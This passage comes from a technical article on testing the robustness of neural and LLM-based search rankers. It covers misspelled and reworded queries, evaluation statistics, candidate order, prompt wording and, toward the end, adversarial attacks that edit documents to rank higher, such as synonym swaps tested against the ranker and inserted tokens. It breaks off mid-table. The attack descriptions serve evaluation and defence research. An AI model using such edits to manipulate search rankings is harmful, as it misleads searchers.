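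The difference between collections probably has to do with query length. MS MARCO queries average about six words and Natural Questions queries about nine, so one damaged word removes a larger share of an MS MARCO query. Consistent with this, Penha and colleagues found that misspellings lowered the seven rankers' average score by 44% on TREC 2019, where queries average 5.5 words, and by 28% on ANTIQUE, where queries average 10.5. The scoring may also contribute, because Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas count a Natural Questions query as a success if any retrieved passage contains the answer, whereas on MS MARCO the retriever usually has to find one particular passage.

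The loss also depends on which word contains the typo. In their main test, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas changed each word with a probability of 0.2, which alters a little over one word in an average MS MARCO query. In a harder test, they put typos only in words other than very common ones such as "the", and MRR@10 fell to 0.118. In another, they put typos only in phrases that the query shared with the relevant passage, often names, and MRR@10 fell to 0.105, 63% below the score for clean queries. They also found larger losses when the misspelled word was rare in the training data.

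Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas removed misspelled words from queries before retrieval and compared the results with those for the misspelled queries. Removal worked well for unimportant words, but it was better to keep important ones, even misspelled, because some pieces of a word may survive the typo, as "robust" and "ness" do when BERT splits "robustnessd".

### Unjudged documents

All these losses depend on relevance judgements, and a changed query can bring up documents that nobody has judged. Since these count as irrelevant, the score may fall even when the ranker has found different relevant documents.

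Suppose a collection has three passages with grade 2 for a query, and a ranker puts them in the first three places. Its nDCG@10 is 1. After a rewording, the ranker puts a new, unjudged passage first and moves the other three to places 2, 3 and 4. The score falls to 0.73, an apparent loss of 0.27.

An assessor then reads the new passage and gives it grade 2 as well. The reworded query's list now has four relevant passages in the first four places, so its score rises to 1. The original query's list lacks the new passage, so its score drops to 0.83. Rewording the query therefore raised the score by 0.17 instead of lowering it by 0.27. If the assessor had found the passage irrelevant, the loss of 0.27 would have been real.

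Penha and colleagues checked whether unjudged documents explained the loss by counting the judged documents in the top ten. On average, the changed queries returned 4.3% more judged documents than the original queries on TREC and 0.4% more on ANTIQUE, so an increase in unjudged documents cannot explain the average loss. However, an average over all variants could hide a generator that brought up many unjudged documents. Reporting the count separately for each generator and ranker would reveal such cases.

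If the count of judged documents falls, the quickest way to find out how much that matters is to remove unjudged documents from both lists and score what remains. In the example above, that gives 1 for both queries, so the apparent loss disappears. But removal ignores the new document's quality, so it would also hide a real loss if the document were irrelevant. Scoring the unjudged documents once as irrelevant and once as highly relevant gives a range of possible results. If the range is too wide to be useful, someone has to read the new documents.

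Missing judgements may be a bigger problem on MS MARCO, where most queries have only one passage marked relevant. Still, they are unlikely to explain the large losses from typos. Zhuang and Zuccon's BERT retriever lost 61% on real typos, even though they had judged its top ten results for both spellings.

### How much 43 queries can show

Even with complete judgements, a different sample of queries would have given a different average loss. To estimate how different, the tester first subtracts the changed query's score from the original's for each query, then calculates the standard deviation s of these differences. For n queries, the 95% margin around the average loss is roughly

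$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Assuming s is 0.3, 43 queries give a margin of 1.96 × 0.3 ÷ 6.56 = 0.09. A measured loss of 0.25 would be clearly above zero, with a range from 0.16 to 0.34. A measured loss of 0.05 could reflect anything from a gain of 0.04 to a loss of 0.14.

| Number of queries | 95% margin if s is 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 43 | 0.090 |
| 200 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 6,980 (the MS MARCO development set) | 0.007 |

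Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries, which is a good reason to use MS MARCO's thousands of sparsely judged queries alongside the few dozen that NIST judged thoroughly. The large set gives precise averages, and the small set shows whether missing judgements distort them.

The value of s depends on the change and the ranker, so a tester should calculate it rather than assume it. On ANTIQUE, swapping two words lowered BERT's nDCG@10 by 0.008, which Penha and colleagues found significant with 200 queries. That means s was below about 0.06, presumably because most queries kept nearly the same score. T5's average loss from back-translation on the 43 TREC queries was more than ten times as large, at 0.094, but was not significant in the published version. Significance depends on sample size and variation as well as the size of the loss, so it does not show which loss matters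 more to searchers.

A loss that is not significant doesn't prove that a ranker is robust, either. If an application can tolerate a loss of 0.05 and a test measures 0.01 with a margin of 0.09, the real loss could be as high as 0.10. A claim of robustness requires the measured loss plus its margin to be below the tolerated loss. That would take about 220 queries if s is again 0.3 and the measured loss stays at 0.01.

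### Repeating random changes

Random generators add another source of chance. Penha and colleagues used one variant per generator for each query, so a different random letter could have given a different score. Suppose the true average loss has a standard deviation of σ_q between queries, while different typos in the same query give losses with a standard deviation of σ_r. With m typos per query, the margin becomes

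$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2/m}{n}}$$

If σ_q is 0.20 and σ_r is 0.22, the standard deviation with one typo per query is about 0.3. With 43 queries, increasing the number of typos per query from one to ten reduces the margin from 0.09 to about 0.06. Testing more typos per query would barely reduce it further, because they provide no information about other queries.

The tester has to average the ten results for each query before calculating the margin. Treating all 430 results as separate queries would give a margin of about 0.03, half the correct one, which could easily make an uncertain result look significant.

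Repeats also show whether a query fails with nearly every typo or only with a few. If the report gives the worst result for each query, it should state the number of typos tried, since the worst of a hundred usually does more damage than the worst of ten.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Campos and colleagues trained each retriever five times with different seeds. On MS MARCO, top-20 accuracy with typos ranged from 41.4% to 42.2%, so variation between training runs cannot explain a loss of 30 percentage points. This range doesn't show how much the result would change with other queries or other typos.

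### Testing many rankers at once

Penha and colleagues compared seven rankers on ten kinds of variant, which makes 70 significance tests per collection. If none of the changes had any effect, about 3.5 of those tests would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 70 tests needs a probability below 0.07%. Penha and colleagues added the correction in the published version. Its table for TREC marks 42 of the 70 losses as significant, although the text still gives the earlier version's 49. All 21 losses from misspellings stay significant, but T5's loss from back-translation does not. Bonferroni is strict when tests overlap, and these share queries and candidates, so some of the losses that dropped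 out may be real.

A table of significant and non-significant losses is also a poor guide to which ranker is more robust. With back-translation on TREC, BERT's loss of 0.098 is significant and T5's loss of 0.094 is not, but the two differ by only 0.004. To compare the rankers, a tester should subtract one ranker's loss from the other's for each query, then calculate the margin of error for the average difference.

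The ranker that scores best in a large comparison is probably ahead partly by luck, especially if several have similar scores. Testing the best few again on new queries gives a fairer estimate of how much accuracy they lose under perturbation. If the lead disappears, it is better to choose between them on cost or accuracy on clean queries.

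## Testing rankers built on large language models

Most of the losses so far have been measured on rankers built on BERT or T5, but many leading dense retrievers now start from language models with billions of parameters. These models process a query from left to right, and the retriever usually uses the vector at the last token to represent the whole query. These models were trained on far more text than BERT, including text with typing errors, so they may handle misspelled queries better.

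### Eight retrievers and five kinds of change

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026), Li and colleagues compared two BERT-style retrievers, Contriever and BGE-M3, with six built on large language models. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed have 4 to 8 billion parameters and extra training on queries that require reasoning, such as those in BRIGHT.

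The queries came from four datasets: 6,980 from MS MARCO, 3,452 from Natural Questions, 7,405 from HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from two articles), and 648 financial questions from FiQA. A program changed each query in five ways, using Zhuang and Zuccon's method for typos and mostly Penha and colleagues' generators for the rest. If a kind of change had two generators, the program picked one at random for each query. Li and colleagues repeated everything with five random seeds and averaged the drop rates in nDCG@10, which they report as positive numbers.

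| Change | How the program makes it | Drop on MS MARCO | Drop on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Changes one word of more than three letters | 6% to 42% | About 24% for Contriever on Natural Questions, less for the rest |
| Synonym | Replaces one word, using WordNet or word vectors | 22% to 27% | Substantial for all eight retrievers |
| Paraphrase | Translates the query and back, or uses a T5 model | 13% to 20% | About 3% on HotpotQA |
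| Keywords | Removes very common words | 3% to 10% | For BGE-M3, about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA |
| Reordering | Swaps two random words | Little difference between kinds of retriever | About 3% for Contriever on Natural Questions, more for several of the larger retrievers |

The retrievers differed most clearly in how well they handled misspellings. The next table shows results on MS MARCO for seven retrievers, omitting ReasonIR because its drop appears only in a chart. The last column is the original score minus the drop, so its values are as approximate as the drop rates.

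| Retriever | Parameters | nDCG@10, original | Drop with one typo | nDCG@10 with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.11 billion | 0.407 | 42% | 0.24 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.56 billion | 0.384 | 17% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.437 | 6% to 12% | 0.38 to 0.41 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 0.449 | 6% to 12% | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.460 | 6% to 12% | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 0.314 | 27% | 0.23 |
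| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 0.323 | 27% | 0.24 |

The general-purpose retrievers Qwen3, Linq and GTE handle typos better than Contriever. They lose at most 12% on misspelled queries, without special training on typos. Contriever loses 42%, close to the drop of around 50% that three groups had measured for BERT-based retrievers. All three general-purpose retrievers probably score about as high on misspelled queries as Contriever does on correct ones.

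The reasoning retrievers DIVER and ReasonEmbed have much lower drop rates than Contriever, but all three score about the same when the query contains a typo. BGE-M3, a far smaller model from 2024, beats DIVER and ReasonEmbed with and without the typo. Building a retriever on a large language model therefore doesn't guarantee good results on misspelled queries.

Replacing words with synonyms brought the two families much closer together. Even GTE, the retriever with the highest original score, would fall from 0.460 to between 0.34 and 0.36 on MS MARCO. GTE was still the most consistently stable of the eight models across the five kinds of change.

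Li and colleagues left BM25 out of these tests. Because BM25 can only match words, including it would have shown how much of each loss comes from the changed words themselves. It would also have shown whether any retriever performed worse than BM25.

### Changed queries that nobody checked

Li and colleagues do not describe checking whether the changed queries kept their meaning, and their examples show why such a check matters. The synonym generator turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Swapping two words in "who plays the doc in back to the future" produced "who back the doc in plays to the future", which breaks up the film's title.

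Penha and colleagues read such queries by hand and accepted about half of the synonym replacements and 57% of the paraphrases on TREC 2019, averaged over the two generators of each kind. Li and colleagues used better word vectors for half of their synonyms, so their share of valid queries may be higher. Suppose it was still 50%, and that the average drop was 24%. If the invalid queries lost 40%, the valid ones lost only 8%. Excluding invalid queries could therefore reduce the measured drop from synonyms by two thirds.

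Repeating the test with five seeds shows how much the result depends on which word the program happened to change, but it doesn't correct for bad queries, because all five runs use the same generators and so contain similar shares of them. Comparisons between retrievers are more reliable than the measured size of the losses, because every retriever faced the same kinds of queries. Even so, a retriever whose results correctly changed with a query's meaning would look worse than one whose results stayed the same.

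Query length probably matters here, as it does for typos. The average HotpotQA query has 17.6 words, about three times as many as the average MS MARCO query. Li and colleagues suggest this partly explains why paraphrasing did so little damage on HotpotQA. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in subject and in how many documents answer a query. Grouping the queries within one dataset by length would test the explanation more directly.

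### Why an average over 30 datasets can mislead

Li and colleagues also ran the eight retrievers and BM25 on unchanged queries from 30 datasets. This part of the study examines new kinds of data rather than perturbation, but averaging losses over several datasets poses the same problem.

The datasets have between 43 and 10,000 queries each. The twelve BRIGHT tasks make up 40% of the datasets but only 3% of the roughly 43,000 queries, while Quora, a collection of duplicate questions, supplies 23% of the queries. The first two rows below are plain averages of the scores Li and colleagues report for each dataset. The other rows come from their statistical model.

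| Way of averaging | BGE-M3 | ReasonEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Every dataset counts equally | 0.328 | 0.427 |
| Every query counts equally | 0.615 | 0.458 |
| Mixed-effects model, by type of task | 0.383 | 0.386 |
| Mixed-effects model, by type of query | 0.419 | 0.174 |
| Mixed-effects model, by source of the documents | 0.377 | 0.294 |

ReasonEmbed leads by 0.10 when the average weights every dataset equally, but trails by 0.16 when it weights every query equally. Both averages are valid, and they differ because they give very different weights to BRIGHT, where ReasonEmbed does very well, and Quora, where it does badly.

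Li and colleagues tried to separate a retriever's quality from the difficulty of the data with a linear mixed-effects model:

$$y_{ikl} = \beta_0 + \beta^{M}_{i} + \beta^{F}_{j} + \beta^{M \times F}_{ij} + u_k + v_{kl} + \varepsilon_{ikl}$$

Here y is the nDCG@10 of retriever i on query l from dataset k, and j is the category of that query or dataset, such as fact checking. The model builds up each score from these parts:

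- β₀ is the general level of the scores.
- β^M is the retriever's overall advantage or disadvantage.
- β^F is the effect of the category on all retrievers.
- β^{M×F} is the retriever's extra advantage or disadvantage in that category.
- u is the difficulty of the dataset and v the difficulty of the query within it, both the same for every retriever.
- ε is whatever remains unexplained.

The β terms are fixed effects, which the model estimates as separate numbers. The u and v terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, so an unusual score in a tiny dataset has limited influence. To compare retrievers, Li and colleagues set u and v to zero and add up the β terms. The sum, called an estimated marginal mean, is the model's predicted score for a retriever in a given category on a dataset of average difficulty.

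By this measure, Qwen3, Linq and GTE outperform the other six systems for tasks, queries and document sources, and their lead is large enough to be convincing. Some of the other results are artefacts of the model.

ReasonEmbed has a marginal mean of 0.045 on documents from online communities, but it scores between 0.355 and 0.564 on the nine datasets in that group, so 0.045 can't describe its performance on a typical one. The mean is this low because u gives each dataset a single difficulty for all retrievers. Quora contributes 10,000 of the group's 11,397 queries, and ReasonEmbed scores 0.485 on it while the other systems score at least 0.769. With every query counted equally, ReasonEmbed scores 0.283 below the nine systems' average in this group. Subtracting 0.283 from the average dataset's score of about 0.328 gives 0.045.

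The model has therefore extrapolated ReasonEmbed's poor result on Quora to datasets where ReasonEmbed does well. The same extrapolation probably produced the near-zero marginal means that Li and colleagues report for ReasonEmbed on how-to questions and requests for advice, which they describe as a near-complete failure. Adding a term for each combination of retriever and dataset would let the model fit ReasonEmbed's weakness on Quora without lowering its estimates for ReasonEmbed on other datasets.

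A tester could apply the same model to perturbations by letting y be the loss on each query and j the kind of perturbation. The tester would still need to report the loss on every dataset so that readers can notice a result like 0.045.

### Predictors of stability

It would be useful to know in advance which retrievers are fragile. Li and colleagues looked at how a retriever's document vectors spread out. They took 100,000 random pairs of documents from each collection and averaged the cosine similarity of their vectors:

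$$\text{cos}(d_m, d_n) = \frac{d_m \cdot d_n}{\|d_m\|\,\|d_n\|}$$

An average near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, while an average near 0 means that they are widely spread. If unrelated documents have similar vectors, their scores for a query may be close, and a small shift in the query vector could change the documents' order.

Retrievers with a higher average similarity had higher drop rates. On MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.91 for misspellings, 0.92 for reordering and 0.97 for synonyms. On Natural Questions, it was 0.92 for misspellings and 0.85 for synonyms. The correlations on HotpotQA were weaker, and paraphrasing showed no consistent pattern.

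These figures come from only seven retrievers, because Li and colleagues left out Contriever, whose scores also depend on the length of its vectors. With seven retrievers, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.98. Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed are also related, since they build on the same family of language models.

Model size also predicted robustness. Across the three sizes of the Qwen3 retriever, the drop from misspellings on Natural Questions went from 17.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% with 8 billion. Larger versions were generally also more robust to synonyms and missing common words, but the gains for reordering and paraphrasing were weaker. Size is a poor predictor across model families, as the comparison of BGE-M3 with DIVER and ReasonEmbed shows.

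Li and colleagues then tried to make the smallest Qwen3 retriever more robust. In one experiment, they trained it on MS MARCO with a penalty for similar document vectors. The average similarity on FiQA fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355, but robustness to the five kinds of change did not consistently improve.

This shows that average similarity can change a lot without affecting the ranking. Simple arithmetic gives one way for that to happen. Subtracting the same vector m from every document vector can greatly reduce their similarity, but

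$$q \cdot (d - m) = q \cdot d - q \cdot m$$

and the last term is the same for every document. With inner products as scores, the order stays exactly as it was.

The other experiment tested whether using context from both sides of a token makes a model more stable. In most language models, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so swapping two words could change the query's vector more than it would in BERT. GTE uses context from both sides, which might explain its stability. Li and colleagues modified the small Qwen3 retriever to do the same and trained it on MS MARCO, but again found no consistent gain. They note that this conversion may need far more training than they gave it, so the result is weaker evidence than the one on vector similarity. GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to show what makes it stable.

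### Longer queries on BRIGHT

In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, published the same month, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues perturbed the queries of all twelve BRIGHT tasks and tested four retrievers: BGE-Large (335 million parameters), E5-Mistral, GTE-Qwen2 and ReasonIR. GTE-Qwen2 appears to be the model that Li and colleagues call GTE, and both studies report an average nDCG@10 of 0.233 for it on the unchanged BRIGHT queries.

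The program paraphrased each query, replaced one to three words with WordNet synonyms, inserted one or two unrelated tokens, or made the query longer or shorter. Abdallah and colleagues call the insertions adversarial, but they do not describe searching for the most damaging tokens, so the insertions are closer to random noise than to an attack. The researchers report the share of its original score each retriever kept.

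ReasonIR kept 78% of its score with synonyms, falling from 0.241 to 0.187, and 82% with inserted tokens. E5-Mistral kept 94% with inserted tokens. BGE-Large kept 98% or 99% under every kind of change. GTE-Qwen2's score rose from 0.233 to 0.245 with synonyms and to 0.243 with inserted tokens.

The two gains may well be due to chance. With 1,384 queries and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the differences, the 95% margin of error is about 0.016, which is larger than either gain. ReasonIR's loss of 0.054 is well outside that margin. Abdallah and colleagues fixed the random seeds but did not report how much the results vary across repeated perturbations, so the margin is only a rough guide.

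| | Li and colleagues | Abdallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average query length | 6 to 18 words | 92 to 819 tokens, depending on the task |
| Synonyms per query | One | One to three |
| Typing errors | Yes | No |
| Check of meaning | None described | None described |
| Change for GTE with synonyms | Down 22% to 27% on MS MARCO | Up 5% |
| Change for ReasonIR with synonyms | Down 22% to 27% on MS MARCO | Down 22% |

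Both studies found GTE very stable, and neither found that training for reasoning makes a retriever more robust. Their results differ on synonyms, which hurt every retriever in one study and mainly ReasonIR in the other.

Query length probably explains most of the disagreement. One synonym changes a sixth of a typical MS MARCO query, while three synonyms change about 3% of a 100-word BRIGHT query. A long question also tends to mention its subject more than once, so one odd word does less damage. In addition, BGE-Large cuts off its input at 512 tokens, which is shorter than the average query in the robotics task, and changes after that point have no effect on the retriever.

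Low scores make BGE-Large's stability less impressive too. It starts at 0.137, below BM25's 0.145, so it has little to lose.

ReasonIR's score fell by 18% when one or two tokens were added to queries of at least 90 or so tokens. Such a large drop is harder to explain in queries this long. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that training on carefully structured queries made ReasonIR sensitive to unexpected tokens. A technical difference between the two runs, such as a missing instruction in front of the perturbed queries, could produce a similar loss. A tester can rule this out by sending the unchanged queries through the perturbation program with zero edits and confirming that the original score comes back.

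To settle the disagreement, a test would need to change the same share of words in short and long queries, using the same retrievers and only synonyms that have been checked.

### The order of the candidates

The order of the candidates is part of a listwise reranker's input. The effect of this order is easy to test because shuffling the candidates leaves the query and documents unchanged, so no one has to check whether their meaning has changed.

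In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several rerankers the same Contriever candidates, both in the retriever's order and in random order. The table shows average nDCG@10 over ten datasets: MS MARCO and nine BEIR datasets from other fields. The first row is a version of DebiasFirst, their proposed method, trained without rearranging the lists.

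| Reranker | Retriever's order | Random order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebiasFirst without rearranged training lists | 0.502 | 0.403 | 0.099 |
| First | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.018 |
| RankZephyr | 0.511 | 0.498 | 0.013 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.004 |
| ListT5 | 0.491 | 0.488 | 0.003 |

Training strongly affects how sensitive a reranker is to the order of candidates. In ordinary training data, the relevant passages are mostly near the top, so a model can learn to favour early positions. When trained without rearranged lists, the reranker lost 20% of its score on randomly ordered candidates. Qiao and colleagues write that First has no protection against this, but its scores in random order are identical to those of a version they trained on randomly shuffled lists, so First was probably trained on shuffled lists too.

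ListT5's average loss is small, but its scores on some datasets changed more. Its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.531 to 0.579 in random order, and without that dataset its average loss would be 0.008.

Qiao and colleagues also moved the relevant passage to each of the 20 places in a prompt. DebiasFirst gave nearly the same results wherever the passage was, while the other rerankers did worse when it came late. But RankZephyr beat DebiasFirst when the passage was in the first three places, as did First and ListT5 in the first four. A good retriever usually puts relevant passages there, so a reranker that ignores its order loses evidence about relevance. DebiasFirst still had the best average when passages were in the retriever's order, so losing this evidence did little harm on these datasets.

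Some order sensitivity comes from the procedure rather than the model. With 100 candidates, a window of 20 and a step of 10, a relevant passage near the bottom must rank in the top half of nine windows in a row to reach the top ten. If it succeeds in each window 95% of the time, it reaches the top ten only 63% of the time. A passage that starts in the top ten goes through only one window.

Rerankers sometimes also omit candidates from their answer, one of the failures that *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* lists. Programs commonly append the missing passages in their original order, so that part of the final ranking simply repeats the input order.

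Reversing the candidates is a harsher test than shuffling them. *ResRank* (2026) describes a reranker that loses more than 0.06 of its average BEIR score when the BM25 order is reversed. The paper points out that a reversed order would rarely occur in a working search engine, because retrievers put the better candidates first. Random order is more realistic when a system merges results from several sources or lists news by date.

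The effect of candidate order also varies between collections. In *InsertRank* (2025), a listwise reranker scored 0.334 on BRIGHT with the candidates in BM25 order and 0.285 with them shuffled. On R2MED, a medical collection, it scored 0.480 in BM25 order and 0.488 shuffled. Adding each candidate's BM25 score to the shuffled prompt raised the BRIGHT result to 0.322 but lowered the R2MED result to 0.445, so including the scores does not reliably compensate for losing the order.

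*Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (2023) explains that the usual precaution with pairwise rerankers is to ask about every pair twice, swapping the documents the second time. A tester can use these calls to count how often the two answers contradict each other. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) extends the idea to whole lists of recommended items. It presents the same candidates in different orders and compares the resulting rankings by how often pairs swap, whether the preferences are consistent with each other, and how similar the lists are. The three measures mostly agreed but could diverge from recommendation quality, so a test also needs nDCG@10.

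### Rerunning an unchanged prompt

Unlike BM25, a language model may return a different list each time it ranks the same candidates, particularly when it generates words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the words are. In *RankLLM*, Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also warn that output can vary in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts. A test of candidate order or prompt wording therefore has to show that the change alters the ranking more than rerunning the same input does.

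The most recent example, *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (October 2026), concerns recommendation rather than search. Rerunning Google's Gemini-3.6 with the same prompt moved the average nDCG@5 by up to 0.014. The rankings for individual users changed much more. Kendall's tau between two such runs was about 0.54, so roughly 23% of item pairs changed order.

With the candidates in three different orders, nDCG@5 was 0.247, 0.234 and 0.245. The original order scored 0.005 above the average of all three, with a 95% range from −0.007 to 0.018. Any average effect of order was too small to distinguish from noise, but the loss could still be as large as 0.018, or 7% of the score. Similar average scores also don't show that a user would get the same list twice.

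*Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) similarly reports that temperature affected the stability of the lists more than their average quality, based on 20 answers to each of 30 prompts at four temperatures. A low temperature is sensible for comparing two orders or prompts, but the test should also include the temperature the real system uses.

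### The wording of the prompt

Unlike a BERT reranker, an LLM ranker also receives instructions with the query and documents. *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (2024) found that the wording of these instructions sometimes affected ranking quality more than the choice of method, such as pointwise or listwise ranking. A study that tests each method with only one prompt may therefore be partly comparing the quality of the prompts.

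Recent results range from almost no effect to a very large one, largely because the changes tested differ so much. In the October 2026 experiment with Gemini-3.6, three natural rewordings of the task changed nDCG@5 by 0.009, −0.011 and −0.002, all within the range seen when rerunning the unchanged task.

*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) tests prompts that assign a role to Llama 3.1 8B. With negative roles, which are meant to make the model rank worse, changing a few words moved nDCG@10 on TREC 2019 anywhere from 0.094 to 0.555. Search engines are unlikely to use such roles. The positive roles, which are closer to prompts that people use, gave steadier results.

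The choice of answer words can also affect a model's accuracy. *FreeRet* (2025) reports that the accuracy of a pointwise reranker of text and images was 5.0% lower when the allowed answers were "Right" and "Wrong" instead of "True" and "False". The model has also learned uses for these words that are unrelated to judging relevance, and these may affect the probabilities that serve as scores.

Some rerankers rank candidates by the model's attention, the internal weights that link the query to each document, rather than by generated answers. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports an average BEIR score of 0.509 for such a method with its usual instruction and 0.504 without one. On Quora, however, an instruction written for finding duplicate questions raised the scores substantially. An average over many datasets can therefore hide the effect of wording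 on a few of them.

The candidates can also hide the effect of a prompt. In *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026), one prompt scored 52% higher than another (0.081 against 0.054) when the test guaranteed good candidates. With candidates from a real retriever, all three prompts scored 0.004 or less and the difference disappeared. The right item was usually missing from those candidates, so no prompt could have ranked it first. A test of prompt wording should first use candidate lists that contain relevant documents, then the full system, to see how much of the effect remains.

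For the 43 queries of TREC 2019, testing every combination of five input orders, three prompts and three repeats would take 19,350 calls with a listwise reranker that needs ten calls per query. Changing one thing at a time takes 3,870 calls over nine runs: the original, four other orders, two other prompts and two repeats of the original. This approach misses cases in which a prompt fails only with a particular order, so any remaining calls are best used to test the worst order with the worst prompt.

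## Testing against documents edited to rank higher

An attack on a ranker can have a high success rate but move very few passages into the top results. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) tested an older attack, PRADA, on passages that started between ranks 51 and 100. The attack raised 59.8% of them, but only 1.2% reached the top ten. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the attack, reported a success rate of 91.4% on passages from the same collection.

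All three figures can be correct. Both success rates count any rise in rank, however small, but they come from tests with different rankers and starting ranks. A success rate means little unless the report also states what the attacker could see of the ranker, how much text they could change, which documents they tried to promote, and how the testers checked the edited text.

### Success rate and rank gain

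The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the edited document reaches the position the attacker wanted. If document i moves from rank r_i to rank r′_i, the success rate for reaching the top k in N attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[r'_i \le k\right]$$

Many papers use a weaker definition and count any rise, so the condition becomes r′_i < r_i. The average rank gain measures how far the documents moved:

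$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - r'_i)$$

Both measures depend on where the documents start. Suppose an attacker edits one document for each of ten queries. Five of the documents start at rank 20 and the other five at rank 90. The new ranks below are invented.

| Starting rank | Ranks after the edit | Any rise | Top ten | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6, 9, 14, 18, 23 | 80% | 40% | 6 |
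| 90 | 12, 35, 48, 60, 75 | 100% | 0% | 44 |

None of the documents that start at rank 90 reaches the first page of results, even though the attack looks much stronger on them by two of the measures. A document at rank 20 can gain at most 19 places, while one at rank 90 can gain 89. Dividing the average gain by this maximum gives 32% for rank 20 and 49% for rank 90. These percentages are easier to compare, but they don't show whether anyone would see the documents.

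The scores also depend on the attacker's access to the ranker. An attacker who can see the new ranking would undo the edit that dropped one document from rank 20 to 23, which would raise the average gain in the first row from 6 to 6.6.

### Synonyms and short insertions

PRADA replaces words in a document with synonyms. Wu and colleagues let the attacker see only a BERT cross-encoder's ranked list of 100 candidates. For each of 200 queries, the attacker tried to promote nine documents, one from each group of ten ranks from 11–20 to 91–100. It could replace at most 50 words in a full document or 20 in a passage.

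The attack raised the ranking of 96.7% of the documents. It succeeded least often on those that started at ranks 11 to 20 (84.5%) and 91 to 100 (87.5%). The overall average implies that it almost never failed between ranks 21 and 90, so a test using only documents from that range would have found a success rate of nearly 100%.

A rise of one place counts as a success in these tests, and crude edits often achieve that. When Wu and colleagues replaced the first 50 words of each document with random words, 65.9% of the documents rose. Replacing the first 20 words of each passage raised only 9.3% of passages. Testers should therefore compare the edits they are testing against a baseline of random edits of the same size.

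Much of PRADA's success comes from trial and error. The attack tries one replacement at a time and keeps it only if the document rises in the ranking. Wu and colleagues tested a version that used random changes rather than calculated ones to guide the choice of synonyms, and it still raised 94.7% of the documents. When they instead removed the step that picks synonyms and checks them against the ranker, success fell to 39.6%.

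Checking where each version ranks helps so much because only one of many replacements has to work. If each replacement had only a 6% chance of raising the document, independently of the others, at least one of 50 would do so 95% of the time. But some search engines would notice or block someone who submitted 50 versions of a page to see where each one ranked.

An attacker who has the ranker's parameters needs far fewer changes, as Wang, Lyu and Anand found in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022). They attacked a BERT cross-encoder by adding tokens to the start of a text. On average, three well-chosen tokens moved MS MARCO passages from below rank 50 into the top three. Three tokens could also push a high-ranked passage down to rank 94 or lower. On longer web documents, five tokens produced about 80% of the largest possible shift.

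Wang and colleagues deliberately did not require the edited documents to read naturally, because they also wanted to find out which words the ranker reacts to. About half of the tokens that moved documents up the ranking were words from the query. Others, such as "tornadoes", worked for many unrelated queries. Query words also raise a document's BM25 score, so scoring the edited documents with BM25 would help separate ordinary word matching from weaknesses specific to the neural ranker.

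Adding text at the start of a document caused much larger shifts than adding it elsewhere, and the ranker processed only the first 512 tokens.

Both studies attacked BERT rerankers in 2022, so their success rates are a poor guide to how vulnerable current systems are. Their designs still matter because later papers use the same attacks for comparison.

### One edit for many queries

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, measured success over groups of related queries, because a shoe seller, for example, wants one page to rank well for "shoes for running", "hiking shoe" and many similar queries. Their MS MARCO test had 200 groups of about 20 queries each. For each group, the attacker tried to promote ten documents whose average rank was between 95 and 100, and could either insert five words or replace 50. The target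 was again a BERT cross-encoder, and the attacker could see only its rankings.

The success rate in this experiment depends on how success is defined. With five inserted words, every document rose for at least half of the queries in its group, 93.4% rose for at least three quarters, and 48.6% rose for all of them. Only 6.5% of attempts moved a document into the top ten.

Attack success also depends on how many words are edited and where. When the attacker replaced words instead of inserting them, success for all queries in the group was 40.1% with 50 replacements, 31.3% with 30 and 12.5% with 10. Moving the five inserted words from the start of the document to the end reduced success from 48.6% to 25.2%.

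Liu and colleagues trained their attack on the same queries and documents they tested it on. This is reasonable for a worst-case test, since a real attacker also works on a particular page, but it doesn't show how well the trained attack would work on a new page without more training.

### A collection that changes

Most tests keep the collection and the ranker fixed during the attack, but a web search engine keeps adding and removing pages, and its ranker may change too. Liu and colleagues simulated three kinds of change, each with four updates, and let the attack adapt along the way. The table shows the results after the last update for attacks that inserted five words.

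| What changes | Rise for every query | Average gain | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
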